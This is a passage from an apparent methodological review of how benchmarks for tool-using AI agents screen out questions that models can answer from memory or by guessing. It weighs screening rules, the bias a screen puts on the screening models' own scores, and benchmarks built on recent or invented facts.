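This made many questions look easy only because their answer was at C, and others look hard because it was somewhere else. If GPT-5.4's three calls had been independent, it would have solved about 95% of the questions with the answer at C and 21% of the others. The answer to the mesh question was B. GPT-5.4 chose C all three times, so the question passed the screen, but a model that nearly always chooses C would have done the same on a trivial question.

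The fixed-order screen had labelled 260 questions easy and 218 hard. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options and repeated the screen, 191 of the 260 easy questions were no longer easy. The paper doesn't report how many hard questions became easy, but its totals imply that 58 did, because GPT-5.4 solved 127 questions after shuffling and only 69 of those (260 − 191) had been easy before.

These derived figures also show that the first set of labels did not predict which questions GPT-5.4 could solve. After shuffling, it solved 69 of 260 "easy" questions and 58 of 218 "hard" ones, or 27% of each group. Of the 212 questions that the original pipeline accepted, only 68 passed the later screens.

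Even after the options are shuffled, their values can still be compared. The right answer was one of the two middle values in 80% of the questions, as in the mesh example, where it is the second largest. Someone who always picked one of the two middle values at random would be right 40% of the time, instead of 25%. To prevent this, the builder has to vary how the right answer ranks by value when writing the options.

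### Good questions lost to luck

A screen on multiple-choice questions also throws away sound questions by chance. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question and picks one of four options at random. The probability that it is right at least twice in three tries is:

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64, or 15.6%

With three independent screens like this, a question has a (54/64)³ chance of surviving, or about 60%. The builder would lose about 40% of the questions even if no model could answer any of them.

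In ToolGate, random guessing would have removed about 40 of the 256 questions in the third screen. GPT-5.5 with its reasoning off removed 49, which is hard to distinguish from luck. If each model either knew an answer or guessed at random, luck would account for about 137 of the 343 questions that the three screens removed. This estimate is rough, and a model that favoured middle values would have guessed correctly more often.

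The screening rule determines how serious this problem is. The table compares four rules for four-option questions. The last column shows how often one screen would catch a question that a model gets right 70% of the time.

| A question goes if the model is right in | Lost to guessing, one screen | Lost to guessing, three screens | Caught if the model is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 3 tries | 57.8% | 92.5% | 97.3% |
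| At least 2 of 3 | 15.6% | 39.9% | 78.4% |
| All 3 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| At least 5 of 8 | 2.7% | 8.0% | 80.6% |

Dropping a question after a single correct unaided answer is far too strict for multiple choice, while requiring three correct answers in three tries misses most questions the model can answer only some of the time. Requiring five correct answers in eight tries catches slightly more of these questions than requiring two in three and loses far fewer good ones, but it takes more than twice as many calls.

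Open-ended questions mostly avoid the trade-off. A model writing out its answer to the mesh question would almost never guess 0.060723, so even one correct answer would be good evidence that it could work the answer out. ToolGate used multiple choice so that every stage could automatically compare its result with the same proposed answer.

### Screening with one model and testing another

Screening with GPT-5.4 and screening with Opus 4.8 produced different results for 167 of ToolGate's 478 questions (34.9%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model family used for screening affects which questions are kept. That is probably true, but two models guessing at random would disagree on 26% of the questions under the same rule, so most of the disagreement could be due to chance.

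*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its screen applies the same logic but hides the question instead of removing a tool. Ovcharov started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options for each question, in eight random orders, and removed the question if Haiku picked the right option in at least five of them. This left 8,128 questions.

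| Model, seeing only the options | Right on the kept questions | Expected from its letter habits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the screening model) | 20.4% | 24.7% |

The questions didn't appear to give away their answers when Haiku was tested, but GPT-5.6 still got half of them right without seeing the question text. The last column is the score a model would get from how often it picks each letter. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions, which can explain its 29.2% score even if the questions gave nothing away.

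The exam has been public since July 2024, so the strong models may have seen it in training. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But they answered those questions no more accurately than the rest, which suggests that memory was not the main reason for their success.

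Haiku's screen removed real shortcuts, but it could not detect those that only a stronger model can use. On a sample of the dropped questions, 11 of 12 other models picked the right option 52% to 79% of the time.

*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), whose questions require agents to search a fixed collection of documents, removed those that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.1 could answer unaided. The paper reports that these models had memorised a surprising range of historical financial statistics. By the time it was written, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the remaining questions from memory, so the screening needs to be repeated as models improve.

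### Screened models score too low

A screen leaves the questions that the screening models missed, which biases their no-tool scores on those questions downwards. *RECON* kept only questions that at most one of its three screening models had answered correctly, so the models' average accuracy on them in the screening run could not have exceeded a third, however much the models knew. Moharir and colleagues report a score of 5.7% without the case files and call it a "downward-biased floor by construction".

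The bias inflates the tool lift too. ToolGate's pipeline kept only questions that GPT-5.5 failed without the software and solved with it. Subtracting the model's score without the software from its score with it would therefore give a lift of 100 points, however few of the final questions needed the software. A fair estimate requires new runs, preferably with models that took no part in the screening.

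Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model can never gain from its own vote in a screen like this, as long as the same answers are used for screening and scoring. Suppose eight models vote, and the screen removes any question that more than half of them answer correctly. One model's vote matters only when exactly four of the other seven are right. Of those questions, the screen removes the ones the model got right and keeps the ones it got wrong.

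To measure the penalty, Li applied this rule to stored results on MMLU, using random panels of models. A model's own vote lowered its score by 6.48 points with eight models on the panel and by 1.03 points with 64. On a coding benchmark with a similar rule, the penalty fell from 4.07 points with eight models to 0.39 with 96. A large panel therefore removes most of the penalty, though few builders screen with 64 models.

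Asking the same models again with a different prompt reduces the penalty but does not eliminate it. In the coding test with eight models, the penalty fell from 4.05 points to 1.24. Models related to the screening models also score slightly lower. When one family made up half of an eight-model panel, other models in that family scored about 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other families, than they would have with a more varied panel.

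These results come from tests without tools, but the proof applies to any benchmark screened this way. Anyone ranking models by no-tool score or tool lift should therefore mark those used for screening, and preferably closely related models too.

### What happens to questions with common answers

A model that guesses common answers is right most often on questions whose answer is common, so screening with it mostly removes those questions. Suppose the builder of the shop benchmark screens its 200 questions with a model that always answers London, card or 2024. The model gets 103 right, and the builder keeps the other 97. The same model scores 0% on those 97, even though its information about the customers hasn't changed.

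After screening, the benchmark can look harder than the job it represents. An agent whose lookups work half the time, and which otherwise guesses these common answers, scored about 76% on the original questions but scores about 50% on the remaining ones. The lower score fairly measures its lookups, but screening can also make scores too low. If a damaged record shows only that the city starts with L, London is a sensible answer for this shop's customers, but it is always wrong on the remaining questions. An agent would therefore lose points for combining weak evidence with reasonable expectations.

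Removing questions that share a common answer can also make another answer common among those left. If the 15 customers who did not pay by card all paid by bank transfer, every remaining payment question has the same answer. The builder should therefore recalculate the guessing floor on the remaining questions.

Haiku's 20.4% in the judges' exam is an example of this effect, falling below the 25% expected from chance because the screen had removed many questions on which the option it tended to pick was right. Other models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku also seemed to lose more, although the link was moderate once Ovcharov excluded Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers hardly depended on what the options were.

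When Ovcharov tried to repair the questions by rewriting the wrong options instead, accuracy fell to 16.8%. This below-chance score is no better than one well above chance, because a model could beat guessing by learning to avoid the options it found most plausible.

### Choosing questions because models fail with the tool

Some benchmark builders choose questions that models fail even with the tool. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for which web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. They tested each question on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions, and Llama 4 Scout, with and without browsing. The hardest set, Seal-0, contains the 111 questions that all five models failed on all of 10 to 15 attempts.

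| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, with search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (used to choose Seal-0) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 6.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 15.3% | 43.2% | 37.8% | 63.8% |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 with and without search because of how the questions were chosen. Search raised its score by 5.5 points on Seal-Hard, which adds 143 difficult questions that did not meet the strict rule, so the zeros don't show that search is useless to it. They also don't show that the Seal-0 questions need search, since GPT-5 answered 15.3% of them unaided, though it was tested after the questions were published and may have seen some of them.

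This method screens out questions that the chosen models can answer from memory, but it also removes those they can answer only by searching, which a benchmark of tool use needs if it is to include easy and moderate cases. *LoHoSearch* (2026) uses a similar filter, dropping search questions that an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 answers correctly across several attempts. Such filters help make a benchmark hard, but a builder who wants to know whether the questions need the tool still has to run models without it.

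### Screens for training questions

Developers also screen the questions they use to train agents. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company prepared web-search tasks for Beam, an open model with about 500 billion parameters. The company dropped questions that a model could answer without search tools. Of the rest, it kept only those that a strong model solved at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, or that the weak model never solved. When a weak model does better than a strong one, the answer key often contains a plausible mistake.

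Reflection AI also removed mathematics and science questions whose answers were easy to guess, including those with unusually common answers such as 0, 1 and π. Rewarding lucky answers could teach a model to guess instead of working through the problem.

Losing good questions matters less in training, where Reflection AI started with more than a million mathematics and science tasks. The rule that compares two models would cause more trouble in a benchmark, because the strong model would lead by at least 12.5 points on every question that the weak model sometimes got right. A later comparison of the two would then partly reflect how the builder selected the questions.

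### Labelling questions instead of dropping them

Benchmark builders can keep the questions that models answer unaided and report them separately. *OenoBench* (2026), a benchmark about wine, labels these questions and limits their share. Its builders first set the limit at 25%, then raised it to 50% after finding that their panel of models judged more questions answerable without the source than people did. Human judgment is a reasonable guide for a test of wine knowledge, but in a benchmark of tool use, a question that a model can answer unaided is a problem whether or not people expect the model to answer it.

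Labels let researchers repeat the analysis with a newer model without rebuilding the benchmark. Readers can also compare scores on the two groups and check whether a screen removed mostly questions with common answers. This requires the builder to publish the results for each question, the screening models, and the rule, including how it treats ties, as Li recommends.

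## Questions about facts the model cannot have learned

A no-tool screen removes questions that current models can answer unaided, but later models may know more. Builders can instead ask about things that no tested model could have learned, because the facts are too recent or the records are private or invented. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, for example, depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the builders made the benchmark.

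### From a recent event to a question

The builders worked in five steps:

1. They collected events from six databases that constantly add new entries. The databases cover world news, films and television, video games, software security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes.
2. They dropped events whose main facts were already available more than 90 days earlier.
3. They scored the remaining events to leave out widely reported ones, which models can pick up within days through later rounds of training.
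4. They removed facts that could still change, such as a film's total box-office revenue.
5. Annotators researched the events and wrote the questions. Each question needed one short answer and at least one clue from the last 90 days, and the answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.

Other people then checked each question. Four models with search tools tried it eight times each, and the checkers looked for any other answer that fitted all the clues. Three people also tried to solve it, and the builders dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Finally, verifiers looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they could replace all of them, the question did not depend on recent facts and was dropped.

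The answer to one question is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The clues are that the director is also the lead actor and that two production companies made the film, one of them named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. That company's web page dates from 2020, but the film's database entry is from 2026.

These rules leave gaps because only a clue has to be recent, so the answer can be an old fact. Another question starts from a security flaw disclosed in 2026 and asks in which year a similar flaw appeared in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, which a model could guess. A solver who recognised the tool from the older clues would also not need the recent one. The filter for obscure events is uneven too. It favours films and games that got little attention, but it gives sports events points for being finals or drawing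 crowds above 50,000, and it gives earthquakes the most points for a magnitude of 7 or more. The builders therefore needed a no-tool run to check whether models could answer the questions from memory.

### Scores with and without tools

Without tools, every model scored below 2%, which is at most six of the 335 questions. Models without tools had scored about 20–45% on BrowseComp-Plus. Scores with tools were also much lower here than on BrowseComp. The table shows averages over four tries.

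| Model | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
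| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* do not seem harder for people than those in BrowseComp. A separate group of annotators tried questions from both benchmarks, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 31% on *LiveBrowseComp* and 30% on BrowseComp, and took about the same time on each. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models scored lower because they could no longer rely on memory.

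### Whether the ranking changes

The paper also argues that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict how well models search. It measures this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, which has its own questions in Chinese, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp*. With only 11 models, the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.93, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

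Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which was last on BrowseComp and sixth on *LiveBrowseComp*. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of 0.92 between BrowseComp and *LiveBrowseComp*, while the correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH stays at about 0.86. So for the other ten models, BrowseComp predicts the order on the new questions at least as well as the order on BrowseComp-ZH.

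DeepSeek v3.2 may be better at searching than its BrowseComp score suggests. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about news from November and December 2025, and DeepSeek v3.2 came first with 84.5%. But its BrowseComp score may not be comparable with the others. *LiveBrowseComp* states that all models used the same search set-up, yet the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists exactly the same scores for this model on BrowseComp (51.4%) and BrowseComp-ZH (65.0%). If both papers took these figures from DeepSeek's own tests, the model's rise in the ranking could partly reflect a change of set-up. Such changes can affect scores a great deal, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 85.9% on BrowseComp in the Qwen report, 19 points more than in *LiveBrowseComp*.

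### Lost memory or thinner web coverage

Recent, obscure facts are harder to recall, and they may also be harder to find, because fewer pages mention them and search engines may not have indexed those pages well. Either difficulty could lower the scores.

The formula for unaided answers gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in scores from BrowseComp to *LiveBrowseComp* memory could explain. Suppose an agent solves a share s of *LiveBrowseComp*, would solve the same share of the BrowseComp questions it doesn't know, and can answer a share b of BrowseComp unaided. Memory would then raise its BrowseComp score by b(1 − s). For MiniMax M2.5, this is 0.445 × 0.72, or 32.0 points, which is nearly all of its fall. For the other five models with known no-tool scores, memory explains only 45% to 57% of the fall. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it explains 12.6 of the 23.1 points lost. These estimates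 lean high because the no-tool scores count a question as correct if any of four tries is correct.

Partial memory might explain some of the rest. An agent that recognises a few of the people or places the clues describe can write better queries, even if it could not have named the answer without the tool.

Later results from small models suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues published scores for several agents that they ran on both benchmarks, using the same software and blocking leaked answers.

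| Agent | BrowseComp | *LiveBrowseComp* | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 66.0% | 41.1% | 24.9 |
| Glasseeker-9B | 61.6% | 31.3% | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52.0% | 29.3% | 22.7 |
| Glasseeker-4B | 49.0% | 21.2% | 27.8 |

Glasseeker-9B is the researchers' own agent, based on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. Larger Qwen-based models could answer only 1.5% of BrowseComp unaided, so this one probably remembers very few of the answers, yet it scored 30 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. Its training may explain the drop. It practised on questions that, like BrowseComp's, combine several indirect clues to one target, and this may have helped it more on BrowseComp than on the new questions. Another possible reason is that the web has less information about the subjects of the new questions.

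The fall in scores would also have been different with a different mix of subjects. Among the 11 models in the original test, scores ranged from 33.3% to 66.7% on sports questions but only from 18.5% to 40.0% on science and technology.

The human results are weaker evidence against thin coverage than they seem. People can find the evidence about equally often for both sets of questions, but a person can use a website's own search page or watch a video, while the agents relied on one search provider that returned up to ten results per query. *LiveBrowseComp* notes that scores may partly depend on what that provider covers.

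If the same model, using the same software, scored higher on the same questions a year later, that would suggest the facts had become easier to find, because the model's memory would not have changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.1% in Pang and colleagues' tests, up from 38.3%, but their software also let agents hand parts of the task to other agents. Their table lists a higher score for Gemini-3-Pro, 51.0%, which they took from another report with its own set-up.

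### Recent news that everyone covered

Zhang and colleagues chose events that were recent but not necessarily obscure. They started from Wikipedia's archive of current events, collected articles about each event from around 100 news outlets, and had GPT-5.1 write questions that required more than one article to answer. A person then checked the 200 questions used in the main test.

Agents found these facts much more easily. With up to five searches and five page visits, four models scored above 80%, and OpenAI's own search service reached 90.0% with GPT-5.2. So a fact can be new without being hard to find. But these questions have fewer obscure clues than those in *LiveBrowseComp*, so wide coverage may explain only part of the difference.

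Prominent events have the drawback of being easier to guess. Without search, the models answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used for drug smuggling. The strike happened after the models were trained, but GPT-5.2 and several other leading models correctly named the CIA, apparently guessing from its history of covert operations abroad.

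### Old facts behind a controlled path

An alternative is to use old facts and control how the agent can reach them. *Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called WebDetective. Many multi-step questions describe the route to the answer, as in "the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes". BrowseComp questions instead list attributes that only the answer fits. WebDetective removes both kinds of hint and asks only who Kane Cornes's father is.

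The agent searches a version of Wikipedia in which the builders have masked names along the intended path, so that each name appears only on the previous page in the path. Kane's page leads to his brother Chad, Chad's to his stepmother Nicole, and Nicole's to her husband, Graham Cornes, who is the answer.

Song and colleagues built these paths by taking questions whose answers were one link away, removing that link, and finding the shortest remaining route. They kept a question only if a Qwen3 model failed it from memory, solved it when given the evidence for every step, and failed it whenever the evidence for one step was missing. After human review, 200 questions remained.

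This can show where a search goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent recall. Graham Cornes is a public figure, and a model that already knows who his sons are can skip the search. The memory check used only one model, so other models may know answers that it did not. The scoring also credits agents that use their own knowledge to shorten the search, which is reasonable for measuring useful behaviour but doesn't rule out recall.

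The scores in the 2025 preprint of *Demystifying Deep Search* suggest that some models took shortcuts. The best, o3-Pro, got 56.0% right. GPT-OSS-120B got 24% right, although the pages it had read and the facts it could recall were enough to answer only 16% of the questions. It must have reached at least a third of its correct answers some other way, such as by guessing or knowing the answer directly. The masked Wikipedia is unlike the real web, where an agent can often find a father's name without first looking up a stepmother.

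### School problems with the numbers hidden

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Agent*, separated the search from the difficulty of the problem. They took school mathematics problems from GSM8K and moved the information needed to solve them into a searchable database of about 32,000 documents. For a problem about a bookshelf with 20 books at the top and 40 at the bottom, the agent would see only the question of how many books there are in total. The two numbers would be in separate documents, such as an inventory. They added names and dates so that the agent could tell one bookshelf from another.

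Because the mathematics is easy, most failures should come from the search. GPT-5 solved 66.8% of the problems and o3 solved 68.5%. The builders can adjust the difficulty by changing the size of the database. When it held only a quarter of the documents, o3's score rose to 81%.

The builders kept the original numbers, so the answers are the same as in GSM8K, a public dataset that many models have probably seen. One GSM8K problem is about Natalia, who sells clips to 48 of her friends in April. A model might recognise the problem from a question about Natalia's clips and recall the total without finding any documents.

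Every model in the main results solved a larger share of the problems than the share for which it found all the documents. GPT-5 found all the documents for 52% of the problems, so at least 15% of its answers were right without the full evidence. DeepSeek-V3 found them all for only 8% but solved 19.4%. Recall could explain this, but so could guessing a missing number or inferring it from another document. DeepSeek-R1's run was close to a no-tool run, because it made almost no tool calls, apparently because it expected a different format. It solved 0.3% of the problems, but this is weak evidence against recall, since a model trying to call a tool may never answer. Changing the numbers in each problem and its documents would remove most of the doubt.

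### Private and invented records

Private or newly invented records rule out recall most directly, as long as they have stayed out of the training data. *τ-Knowledge* uses a fictional bank, and agents completed only about 2% of the tasks without the bank's documents. Such benchmarks leave out the unreliable pages and conflicting accounts found on the open web, so a good score is weaker evidence of how an agent would search there.

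Such records don't prevent guessing or deduction. A model can score 51.5% on the invented shop by guessing, and models answered about 12% of the questions in *RECON* without reading its invented case files. An agent may also infer the names of database fields if they follow common conventions. Outside researchers cannot check questions that are kept secret, but publishing the records lets later models learn the answers.

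### How fresh questions go stale

Recent facts are unknown to models only until developers train one on newer text. A newer agent that has learned some of the answers will then score higher than an older one, even if it searches no better.

Builders can respond by writing new questions. Zhang and colleagues plan to do so every quarter, using questions from the latest two months of news for testing and older ones for development and training. Their first release, with over 1,000 questions, cost about $700 because models did most of the work. The human reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed the automated checks, but the six models tested on both the reviewed and unreviewed sets ranked in the same order.

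Human-written questions cost far more to replace. For each question that *LiveBrowseComp* kept, three people had each searched for at least 30 minutes without solving it. At about $9.60 an hour, that check alone cost at least $4,800 across all the kept questions. A new set may also be easier or harder than the last, so builders need to run some of the same models on both before comparing scores.

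Updating only the answers takes less work but is less effective. FreshQA keeps the same questions and updates the reference answers as the world changes. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro still answered 74.3% of the questions correctly, and 46.8% of those whose answers change fastest. Zhang and colleagues note that many answers change slowly and predictably, so an old answer may still be right.

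If new questions are too expensive, researchers can repeat the no-tool run with each new model. They should include an older model as a control, because a higher score does not always mean that models have learned the answers. SealQA reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 scored 15.0% without search on its Seal-Hard set, but Zhang and colleagues later measured 26.8%. If both tests used the same version of GPT-4.1, the model had learned nothing in between, so the difference must come from something else, such as the prompt, the grading or updated reference answers.
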